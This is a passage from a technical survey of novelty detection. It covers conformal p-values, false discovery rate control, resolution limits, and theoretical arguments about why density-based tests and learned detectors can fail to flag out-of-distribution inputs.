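The construction extends the Beta argument. The realised false alarm rates at the cut-offs $1/(n+1), \dots, n/(n+1)$ have the same joint distribution as $n$ independent uniform numbers sorted in increasing order, $U_{(1)} \le \dots \le U_{(n)}$. Bates and colleagues find bounds $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $U_{(i)}$ is at most $b_i$, and replace the ordinary p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. Whenever the bounds hold, an inlier's new p-value is at most $b_i$ with probability no more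 than $b_i$.

Many sequences of bounds have this property, and the choice affects power. Small p-values decide what a test flags, so the bounds should be tightest there. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a sequence based on a generalisation of Simes's inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to 0.0046. A standard bound that adds the same margin everywhere would raise the smallest one to about 0.04. (The paper gives more than 0.1, but its own formula yields 0.04.)

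The Simes bounds make tests of single inputs conservative. However large the calibration set, a test at level 0.05 behaves like an ordinary test at 0.0375 or less. Bates and colleagues therefore also use simulation to build a sequence that keeps the bounds tight for the smallest p-values and lets the test approach its nominal level as $n$ grows.

### Many inputs at once

At level 0.05, a valid test flags about 500 of every 10,000 inliers. If a person has to investigate each flag, the share of flags that are false is more useful to know. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, where the share counts as zero if the test flags nothing.

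The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $m$ inputs and a target rate $q$, it sorts the p-values as $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest $k$ with

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m},$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. At a cut-off $t$, one expects at most $mt$ false flags, so if the test flags $k$ inputs, $mt/k$ estimates the share that are false. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below $q$.

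With ten inputs and a target of 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags four inputs. It flags the third even though its p-value is over the limit of 0.03, because the fourth p-value is within its limit of 0.04 and every input with a smaller p-value is flagged too.

#### Why the shared calibration set matters

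The procedure's guarantee is a classical result for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because each input is ranked against the same calibration scores. A calibration set with unusually few high scores makes every p-value smaller. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two inliers is $1/(n+2)$, about 0.001 for 999 calibration inliers.

Such a small correlation can still matter when a test combines many p-values, as Fisher's rule does to test whether a batch contains any novel input. For a batch of $m$ inliers, the correlations multiply the variance of Fisher's sum by about $1 + m/n$. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, Fisher's rule at level 0.05 raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time on average, and at least 71.7% of the time for the worst tenth of calibration sets. With batches of ten and 1,000 calibration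 inliers, the same formula gives an average of only 5.1%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't have this problem. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are positively dependent, in the sense that the larger one inlier's p-value is, the more likely the whole collection is to have large values. Intuitively, a large p-value suggests that the calibration set has many high scores, which raise the other p-values too. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence.

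The proof is short. Let $R$ be the number of flags. When $R = k$, the procedure flags inlier $i$ exactly if $p_i \le qk/m$, and that inlier then adds $1/k$ to the share of false flags. So inlier $i$ contributes

$$\sum_{k=1}^m \frac1k \Pr\!\Big(p_i \le \tfrac{qk}{m},\, R = k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{q}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \Pr\!\Big(R = k \,\Big|\, p_i \le \tfrac{qk}{m}\Big),$$

because $p_i \le qk/m$ has probability at most $qk/m$. It remains to show that the last sum is at most 1. Larger p-values mean fewer flags, so positive dependence makes $\Pr(R \le k-1 \mid p_i \le t)$ increase with $t$. Therefore

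$$\Pr\!\Big(R = k \,\Big|\, p_i \le \tfrac{qk}{m}\Big) \le \Pr\!\Big(R \le k \,\Big|\, p_i \le \tfrac{qk}{m}\Big) - \Pr\!\Big(R \le k-1 \,\Big|\, p_i \le \tfrac{q(k-1)}{m}\Big).$$

Summing the right-hand side over $k$ gives $\Pr(R \le m \mid p_i \le q) = 1$. Each inlier contributes at most $q/m$ to the false discovery rate, so the rate is at most $q$ times the share of inputs that are inliers.

Novel inputs can depend on one another in any way. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) requires the scores of the calibration and test inliers to be exchangeable given the scores of the novel inputs.

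If novel inputs are common, the bound leaves some of the error allowance unused. Storey's correction recovers it by estimating the share of inliers from the large p-values, which mostly belong to inliers. If 4,000 of 10,000 inputs have p-values above 0.5, there are probably about 8,000 inliers, and the procedure can run at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 instead of 0.1. The correction can fail when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works for conformal p-values.

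#### Results on real data

These guarantees are again averages over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues measured how much results vary between calibration sets on seven standard tabular datasets, including card transactions and mammography records. They scored novelty with an isolation forest, which gives high scores to points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Calibration sets had up to 2,000 inliers, a tenth of the test inputs were novel, and the target false discovery rate was 0.2. The table compares ordinary conformal p-values with calibration-conditional ones at $\delta = 0.1$. The false discovery rates are 90th percentiles across random data splits.

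| Data | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, conditional | Average power, ordinary | Average power, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Cover | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
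| ALOI | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary p-values, the false discovery rate averaged over splits was 0.202 on Digits and below the target on the other six datasets, far below it on Cover (0.099) and ALOI (0.025). The 90th percentile of the rate across splits was between 0.23 and 0.30 on every dataset except ALOI. The conditional p-values lowered this percentile to about 0.2 or less. They barely reduced power on Shuttle, where the score separates novel inputs well, but reduced it by more than three-quarters on Digits.

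On ALOI, both versions met the target but detected nothing. The isolation forest apparently doesn't rank ALOI's novel inputs high enough, and no calibration method can fix that.

### The resolution limit

With $n$ calibration inliers, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, however strange the input. Nineteen inliers are enough to make it possible to flag a single input at level 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs much smaller p-values when it screens many inputs.

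With 10,000 inputs, a target of 0.1 and 999 calibration inliers, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $k/100{,}000$, and no p-value can be below 0.001. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs have a p-value of 0.001, or at least 200 have p-values of 0.002 or less, and so on, so it always flags either no inputs or at least 100.

Suppose 60 of the inputs are novel and all of them score higher than every calibration input. Typically about ten inliers will too, so 70 inputs share the smallest p-value. The procedure then usually flags none of them, even though the score has ranked the novel inputs almost perfectly.

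In general, flagging as few as $k$ inputs requires

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{m}{qk}.$$

Flagging $k = 60$ inputs requires 1,666 calibration inliers, and flagging a single input requires 99,999. Calibration-conditional p-values make the limit stricter. If the smallest possible p-value is 0.0046, the procedure would need about 460 inputs at that value to flag any.

Holding out more inliers leaves fewer for training the score. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that use the same inliers for both purposes. One method divides the inliers into, say, ten parts, trains ten models, each on all but one part, and scores every inlier with the model that didn't see it. This gives finer p-values, but its guarantee is less exact than that of a simple split. Their software can also replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. This removes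 the guarantee, because the smallest p-values then depend on the shape of the curve where there are no calibration scores.

### Using the test inputs to improve the score

A fixed score doesn't use what the novel inputs in a batch have in common. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) introduces AdaDetect, which learns a score from the batch. It trains a classifier to distinguish the training inliers from a pool of calibration inliers and test inputs, and uses the predicted probability that an input belongs to the pool as its novelty score. Since only novel inputs make the pool differ from the training set, the classifier should give them the highest scores. Blanchard and colleagues had a similar idea earlier, and AdaDetect adds finite-sample control of the false discovery rate.

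The calibration inliers now influence the score, which is not allowed with a simple split. The p-values remain valid because the classifier is trained without labels that separate the pool's calibration inliers from its test inputs, so it can't favour either group. This symmetry is easy to break by accident. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* that a random forest with a fixed seed samples its data by row number, so its scores can depend on the order of the stored inputs, and therefore sorts the pool into a standard order before training.

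#### Comparing like with like

PLUM, the object detector test described earlier, ranks each box only among boxes of similar size and position. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of comparison for context that varies continuously in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*. One of their examples is hourly bicycle rentals, which normally peak around 8:00 and 18:00, so a count that is ordinary at 8:00 may be very strange at 3:00.

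Comparing the test input only with similar calibration inputs leaves few to compare it with. If 999 calibration hours are spread evenly over the day, each hour of the day has about 42, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.023. Wu and colleagues therefore first estimate how high each input's score is for its context, giving more weight to inputs with similar contexts. They do this for every calibration input and the test input, then rank the test input's estimate among those of the whole calibration set. This ranking makes the p-value valid even if the estimates are poor, and allows it to be as small as 0.001 again.

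The first step also uses the other test inputs, giving less weight to those that look novel. For $n$ calibration inliers, $m$ test inputs and a chosen weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, part of the estimation error shrinks as if there were $n + \omega m$ inputs. Another part depends on how well the method identifies novel inputs.

These p-values no longer have the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof requires. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues add each test input $j$ in turn to the calibration set, recompute the other p-values, and count how many inputs the procedure would flag if $p_j$ were zero. Swapping input $j$ with a calibration inlier would not change this count, $R_j$, so it contains no information about the rank of $j$. Input $j$ becomes a candidate if $p_j \le \alpha R_j/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. Because the counts can differ between inputs, a random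 pruning step then selects the final set from the candidates. The theorem for the false discovery rate requires test and calibration inputs to have the same distribution of contexts.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use context differently, to decide which inputs to treat with more suspicion. For example, if network attacks concentrate in certain working hours, a moderately strange input from those hours is more suspicious than the same input at another time. Dividing the p-values of inputs from those hours by a larger weight accounts for this, but the results are no longer valid p-values.

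One solution is to pair each test input with an extra held-out inlier, called its mirror, and divide both p-values by the same weight. A test input is flagged as novel if its weighted p-value is below a cut-off and smaller than its mirror's. If the test input is an inlier, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller value, so the number of mirrors that meet the same condition estimates the number of inliers wrongly flagged. If 60 test inputs and 5 mirrors meet it, the estimated share of flags that are false is $(1+5)/60 = 0.10$. The weights can be learned from the test data, provided that swapping a test input with its mirror wouldn't change them.

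The method needs one mirror per test input, in addition to the calibration set. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it flags either no inputs or at least ten at a target of 0.1. For 10,000 test inputs, the earlier minimum was 100, and the reduction to ten comes from the 10,000 additional inliers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would also have a minimum of ten if its calibration set contained all 10,999 held-out inliers.

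### Bounding the actual share of false flags

The false discovery rate is an average, so the share of false flags in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also requires choosing the target rate in advance. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the share of false flags in the batch that holds at all cut-offs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so a user can look at the results before choosing a cut-off.

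The bound uses the fact that inliers' p-values depend only on how their scores rank against the calibration scores. Without ties, the joint distribution of these ranks is the same for every novelty score and every training distribution, so it can be simulated by ranking random numbers. Song and colleagues count the inliers with p-values below each cut-off in many simulations, then choose a curve that few simulations exceed at any cut-off. Dividing the curve's height at a cut-off by the number of inputs flagged there gives the bound.

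With 999 calibration inliers and a p-value cut-off of 0.01, the test falsely flags ten of 1,000 new inliers on average. The standard deviation of this count would be 3.1 if the p-values were independent, but the shared calibration set raises it to 4.4. With 90% probability, there are at most 16 false flags. If the test flags 40 of 1,000 inputs at this cut-off, the estimated share of false flags is up to a quarter based on the average, or up to 40% based on the 90% bound. A bound that holds at all cut-offs together has to be somewhat looser.

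Bates and colleagues bound the false alarm rate over an unlimited supply of future inliers, while Song and colleagues bound the share of false flags in one finite batch, accounting for random variation in both that batch and the calibration set. In 100 repetitions of an experiment on predicted interactions between drugs and proteins, Song and colleagues' bounds consistently stayed above the true share and were much tighter than earlier bounds based on general inequalities.

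### The price of not trusting a model

Someone with a correct model of the inliers can calibrate without holding any out. Pournaderi measured how much this helps in simulations where the inliers really follow a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Each batch of 200 inputs contained ten novel ones, five shifted in one coordinate and five in all 20. The target false discovery rate was 0.1, and all methods received the same reference inliers.

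The parametric tests fit a Gaussian to all the reference data and calibrate by simulating from the fit. One uses the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Pournaderi's own tests measure how far each coordinate lies from its predicted value given the coordinates before it, repeat this for twelve random orderings of the coordinates, and combine the evidence. The conformal methods use half the reference data for calibration in most cases. The figures are the shares of novel inputs detected, averaged over 200 batches:

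| Test | 400 reference inliers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, best combination of orderings | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Parametric, Mahalanobis distance | 0.336 | 0.338 | 0.369 |
| Conformal, Mahalanobis distance | 0.038 | 0.183 | 0.336 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.073 | 0.405 | 0.520 |
| AdaDetect with a random forest | 0.003 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| AdaDetect with logistic regression | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.063 |

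The two Mahalanobis rows use the same form of score, so comparing them shows most directly how much calibration on held-out data reduces detection. The conformal version detected about a ninth as many novel inputs as the parametric one with 400 reference inliers, and nine-tenths as many with 2,000. The resolution limit partly explains the first column, since with 200 calibration inliers the procedure can flag either no inputs or at least ten.

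These simulations favour the parametric tests because the data follow the model those tests assume. Even so, with only 80 reference inliers, plugging the estimated covariance into the chi-squared formula gave a false discovery rate of 0.80 instead of 0.1. Pournaderi's calibration by simulation corrected this, but it depends on the inliers being Gaussian. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of photographs. The flow used in SITN, for example, left patches of background visible in what should have been pure noise.

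The two approaches also test different hypotheses. A parametric test checks whether the new inputs fit the model, while a conformal test checks whether they come from the same distribution as the reference inliers. If the model misdescribes the inliers and the new inputs in the same way, a parametric test can reject the model, but a conformal test has no difference to detect. The conformal hypothesis is the relevant one for deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution.

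AdaDetect did worse than every fixed score in the comparison, although it was designed to improve on them. Pournaderi attributes this to the experiment having only ten novel inputs among 190 inliers, which gives a classifier very little to learn from.

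## The view that a test needs an assumption about novel inputs

Calibration controls the false alarm rate of any score, but a calibrated test can still detect nothing, as happened with the isolation forest on ALOI. According to the fifth view, better knowledge of $P$ can't solve this problem in general, because power also depends on $Q$. Three separate arguments support this view: every test has blind spots, density depends on the choice of coordinates, and a finite training set doesn't reveal where novel inputs begin.

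### Every test has blind spots

For any test with false alarm rate $\alpha$, let $A$ be the set of inputs it accepts, and let $Q$ be $P$ restricted to $A$. Sampling from $Q$ means drawing inliers and discarding those that the test flags. The test never flags a draw from $Q$, so its power against $Q$ is zero. Yet the flagged region has probability $\alpha$ under $P$ and 0 under $Q$. No other region has a larger difference in probability, so the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is $\alpha$.

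This particular $Q$ is not much of a threat. Everything it produces could have come from the training distribution, and even the most powerful test against it at level 0.05 catches only 5.3% of its draws. A batch is more informative than a single draw, because the original test flags none of 100 draws from $Q$ but would flag none of 100 inliers only 0.6% of the time.

Other blind spots are more serious. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary photograph, a test that accepts that photograph will never detect the fault. But if $P$ is continuous, the total variation distance between $P$ and the distribution of the frozen camera's images is 1, the largest possible, and a test designed for this fault would catch it every time.

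A test can't do well against all such distributions even on average. Suppose that $P$ consists of ten equally common classes and that $Q$ contains only one of them. Averaged over the ten choices of class, the test's power is exactly its level $\alpha$, because $P$ is the average of the ten class distributions. If one class is horses and a test at level 0.05 flags 14% of them, it flags an average of only 4% of the other nine classes.

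Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result for any novelty score that can be the same for different inputs, even if the score uses exact knowledge of $P$. For any such score, there is a $Q$ different from $P$ against which the power equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

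The proof constructs $Q$ by drawing a score from the distribution of inliers' scores, then drawing an input with that score, with some of these inputs made less likely than they are under $P$. Inputs from $Q$ and $P$ then have different distributions, but their scores have the same distribution, so no rule based on the scores can distinguish $Q$ from $P$.

For example, let $P$ be a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, with the log density as the score. Let $Q$ be the distribution we get by rotating each draw from $P$ about the origin until its two coordinates are equal. Each draw keeps its distance from the origin, and therefore its density under $P$, but $Q$ lies entirely on a diagonal line that has probability zero under $P$. The typicality score fails too, because it depends only on the density. Averaging either score over a batch doesn't help, since a hundred scores from $Q$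 have the same distribution as a hundred scores from $P$.

Comparing the two coordinates would expose this $Q$ immediately. But adding that comparison creates a new test, which has blind spots of its own.

The usual reply is that novel inputs don't come from a $Q$ chosen to defeat the test. This is reasonable for broken cameras and unfamiliar animals, though not for attackers who know how the detector works. A test may well have high power against everything a particular system will encounter, but nobody can prove this from $P$ alone.

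### The best test depends on a ratio

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, mentioned earlier, the most powerful test thresholds the ratio of $q$, the density of novel inputs, to $p$. To see why, let $F$ be the set of inputs where $q(x)/p(x) > k$, with $k$ chosen so that $P(F) = \alpha$. Let $G$ be the set that some other test with the same false alarm rate flags. Any inputs in both sets contribute equally to the power of both tests. The remaining parts, $F \setminus G$ and $G \setminus F$, have equal probability under $P$. Since $q > kp$ on the first and $q \le kp$ on the second,

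$$Q(F\setminus G) \;\ge\; k\,P(F\setminus G) \;=\; k\,P(G\setminus F) \;\ge\; Q(G\setminus F).$$

The ratio test therefore has at least as much power as any other.

The ratio $q/p$ depends on $q$ as well as $p$, so the best test for the same inliers changes with the novel inputs. In this table, the inliers follow $N(0,1)$ and every test has a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column is for the narrow cluster from *FLatS*, which has a standard deviation of 0.1.

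| Flagged inputs | Power against $N(2,1)$ | Power against $N(-2,1)$ | Power against the narrow cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x > 1.645$ | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| $\lvert x\rvert > 1.96$ | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| $\lvert x\rvert < 0.063$ | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

The first test is the best possible if novel inputs follow $N(2,1)$, the second if they follow a wider normal distribution centred at zero, and the third if they come from the narrow cluster. The inliers give no reason to prefer one of these tests over the others.

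The lemma also implies that a wrong model of $P$ can make a better detector than the true one. A model with density proportional to $p/q$ does not match the distribution of the inliers, but flagging inputs with low density under that model is the best possible test against $Q$.

Zhang and colleagues produced a mild case of this with images. They needed a training distribution with a known density, so they used the distribution of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The smaller Glow was the worse model, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the original. But with celebrity portraits as novel images, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true likelihood. The difference is small, but it shows that the true density isn't always the best score.

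The one important exception is when $P$ and $Q$ have disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is roughly the region where it can produce inputs. Then $p$ is zero at every novel input and positive at every inlier, so the true density separates them perfectly whatever $q$ looks like. Zhang and colleagues think CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports, so they blame the high likelihoods of house numbers on errors in the models. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

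### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different problem that remains even if $p$ is known exactly. Suppose $X$ follows $N(0,1)$, and replace each value $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that $X$ is at most $x$. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1. The point $x=0$ becomes 0.5 and $x=3$ becomes 0.9987, and both have density 1.

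The map loses no information, because $x$ can be recovered from $\Phi(x)$. But after the mapping, a test that flags low density gives every input the same score, and its p-value for $x=3$ rises from 0.0027 to 1. A test for typicality fails too, because every input has exactly the average log density. The same construction works in higher dimensions if it maps each coordinate through its conditional distribution function given the earlier coordinates.

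The change-of-variables formula that GPND and normalising flows use divides the density at each point by the factor by which the map stretches volume there. A map that stretches space by the right amount at each point can therefore give the points almost any densities. Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any continuous target density that stays above some positive number, provided $p$ is positive on a convex region. Their map changes only one coordinate, and with $1/p(x)$ as the target, it reverses the ranking of all inputs by density.

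Choosing a standard distribution for the new coordinates doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a suitable map can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This matters for methods such as SITN, which map images to Gaussian noise, because many maps do this perfectly, and different maps can send the same image to different noise vectors.

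#### Is invariance too much to ask?

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a continuous, invertible change of representation shouldn't change which inputs a detector flags as novel. They argue by analogy with classification. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after conversion to another file format, and a perfect classifier for the old format also works perfectly for the new one if it first converts the file back. Whether the photograph is novel shouldn't depend on the format either.

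One objection is that coordinates contain useful knowledge. Pixel values record brightness, which is somewhat related to what people consider similar, whereas the map to a uniform distribution is artificial and requires knowing $P$. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a good representation helps when data are limited, and that people rarely design formats to mislead density tests. But they reply that ordinary image formats depend on camera settings, processing and resizing that nobody chose for novelty detection.

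Ordinary conversions of pixel values can also change densities substantially. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, squaring them is roughly how a screen converts stored values into light. Squaring stretches the scale near a value $v$ by a factor of $2v$, which divides the density by the same factor. The density of a nearly uniform dark image with values around 0.2 therefore grows by a factor of 3 per pixel value relative to a bright one with values around 0.6. Over 3,072 pixel values, this changes the difference in log density by about 3,375 nats, more than the gap of 2,300 nats between photographs and house numbers under Glow.

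Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with about one in a thousand white. The white pixels fill a volume of colour space a thousand times smaller than the black ones, so both have the same density. A test that uses the exact density accepts the white pixels, which stand out to any viewer, and flags only a rare dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

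For text, the corresponding choice is how to split it into tokens, the units to which a language model assigns probabilities. The change-of-variables formula doesn't apply to discrete inputs, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that dividing or grouping them differently also changes the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues object that no invertible map can move a point into the support of $P$ from outside it, so novel inputs outside the support always keep zero density. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that $p$ is positive everywhere, because deep density models spread probability over the whole input space. They add that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the supports overlap.

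But such an overlap can be harmless for detection. $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$ overlap everywhere, but a threshold at 5 misclassifies fewer than one in a million draws from either. The coordinate argument is therefore a stronger objection to using density as the score than to detection itself.

#### Why likelihood ratios escape

Let $b$ be the density of a second distribution, called the background. A change of coordinates divides $p$ and $b$ by the same factor at each point, so the ratio $b/p$ doesn't change. For example, a background that is uniform between −10 and 10 has density 0.05 at both $x=0$ and $x=3$. After the map $\Phi$, its density is 0.125 at the first point and 11.3 at the second. The inlier density is now 1 at both points, so the ratios are still 0.125 and 11.3.

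Le Lan and Dinh describe the background as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. A rule that flags low-density inputs implicitly assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. Anyone who uses such a rule has therefore made an assumption about $Q$ by choosing the coordinates, perhaps without noticing. This holds even if the invariance principle is too strict.

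### What a detector can learn from inliers

A real detector has to learn about $P$ from a finite training set. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the question is whether more training data would eventually produce a good detector. The learner receives labelled inliers and returns a classifier that can either choose a known class or flag the input as novel. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, the classifier's overall risk is

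$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its expected losses on inliers and novel inputs. A domain is a pairing of an inlier distribution with a novel one. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some learner's expected risk approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers $\mathcal H$ can achieve, at a rate that holds for every domain in the collection.

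The learner sees neither the novel inputs nor $\pi$, so the classifier it returns has to work for every value of $\pi$. Fang and colleagues show that this requires

$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R_{\text{out}}(h) \quad\text{for every } \pi < 1.$$

A single classifier must be able to come arbitrarily close to both the best result on inliers and the best result on novel inputs.

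This condition fails when inliers and novel inputs overlap. Suppose there is one known class, inliers are uniform between 0 and 1, and novel inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. If half of all inputs are novel, no classifier can have an error rate below 25%. But a classifier that accepts every input makes no errors on inliers, and one that flags every input makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection isn't learnable over all possible domains, except in the trivial case where the family has only one way to divide inputs into known and novel.

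Disjoint supports don't guarantee learnability either. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability, and networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove that a family with finite VC dimension still can't learn detection over all domains with disjoint supports if it can flag any given input and there is no limit on how many inputs its classifiers can accept.

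They do prove that large enough fully connected networks can learn detection over these domains if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size. But the guarantee has little practical value. A learner could satisfy it by memorising the training images and flagging everything else, and it would then wrongly flag almost every image drawn from $P$ until the training set contained most of the images that $P$ can produce.

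#### Letting the sample size vary

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that achieves a chosen accuracy in every domain. Non-uniform learnability allows the sample size to depend on the domain, as long as the learner eventually stops and is accurate with high probability.

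Even this is impossible if the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint. Suppose inliers are uniform between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and all novel inputs fall in the middle of it. After any finite number of draws, the gap may be too small to notice. The learner has to accept almost everything between 0 and 1 to do well when there is no gap, so it will accept the novel inputs for most positions of the gap.

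Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility proof covers learners that can return any rule, so a larger network wouldn't help. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is sufficient whenever the family contains a perfect classifier. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every domain. For $\pi = 0.1$, this bound is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

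The results improve with further assumptions. All rows of this table assume disjoint supports:

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with one sample size for all domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width between the supports | Yes | If the inliers' support has a known maximum diameter |
| $p$ or $q$ is smooth, with known constants | Yes | If the inliers' support has a known maximum diameter |
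| The inliers' support is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The inliers' support is convex and $P$ has a density | Yes | No |

These are worst-case results because the learner must succeed in every domain the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that an average-case analysis might be more favourable, and acknowledge that current theory doesn't explain how well detectors work in practice.

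### Assumptions that restore power

The proof for a known gap assumes that every novel input is more than $\tau$ from the support of $P$. Its detector accepts an input if it falls inside a ball of radius $\tau$ around any training input. The detector never accepts a novel input, and its false alarm rate falls as the balls cover more of the inliers.

This method can require too many balls to be practical. Suppose inliers are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $\tau = 0.5$. Each small ball then covers at most $2^{-d}$ of the volume. Accepting 95% of inliers therefore requires at least about a million training inputs in 20 dimensions, and far more than anyone could collect in 3,072 dimensions. The method is practical only if the inliers vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which is the assumption behind GPND, or if a network's features provide a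 wide gap.

A smooth $q$ can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which means that for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$,

$$\lvert q(x)-q(y)\rvert \le C\,\lvert x-y\rvert^{\gamma}.$$

Since $q$ is zero at every inlier, it can't exceed $Cr^\gamma$ within a distance $r$ of one. In one dimension with $C=\gamma=1$, the interval within 0.01 of an inlier contains at most 0.01% of novel inputs. A test can therefore safely accept inputs in small balls around the training inputs again. The assumption rules out the frozen camera, whose inputs all fall on one point.

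If $p$ is smooth instead, it has to fall to zero before reaching the support of $Q$. The learner can then estimate the density of the inliers and accept inputs where that density is high enough. This gives Bishop's low-density rule a guarantee, but only when the supports are disjoint and $p$ is smooth in the coordinates used.

#### Background models

In a likelihood ratio, the background model represents the assumption about $Q$. Zhang and colleagues describe three choices of background model from earlier work. Ren and colleagues trained one on perturbed versions of the training data, Serrà and colleagues used a general image compressor, and Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a model on a broad collection of images.

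A compressor can serve as a background model because storing an image in $L$ bits corresponds to giving it a probability of about $2^{-L}$. A smooth, simple image may have a high likelihood under a model of the training data, but it also has a short code, so its simplicity no longer raises the ratio of the two probabilities.

The three backgrounds represent different guesses about novel inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note that the best one depends on $Q$. Their theorem also applies to likelihood ratios, which, like any other score, fail to detect some novel distributions. They argue that comparing detectors is useful only after specifying which novel distributions are relevant.

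#### Examples of novel inputs

Training on examples of novel inputs is the most direct way to build an assumption about them into a detector. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN on Fashion-MNIST with the usual objective, low likelihood detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 0.097. Adding a term that lowered the likelihood of digits during training raised the AUROC to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only slightly, from −1,550 to −1,562 nats.

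This shows that the network can separate the two datasets while still modelling clothing well, but not that it would detect other kinds of outlier, because the training and test outliers were both digits. Fang and colleagues note that methods with access to outliers perform much better, but call that access a strong assumption.

With a large enough unlabelled batch from deployment, Blanchard and colleagues' ratio method or AdaDetect can replace guesses about novel inputs, so nobody has to choose a background or collect outliers in advance.

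## Why generative models give unfamiliar images high likelihood

Researchers still disagree about why Glow gives images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. The model may estimate the density badly where it has no training data, in which case better models could make density tests work. But the true density of the photographs may also be high at images of house numbers, and then density tests would fail even with a perfect model.

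### How a perfect model can fail

Let $p$ be the density that a model assigns and $Q$ the distribution of novel inputs. The average log-likelihood of novel inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q, p).$$

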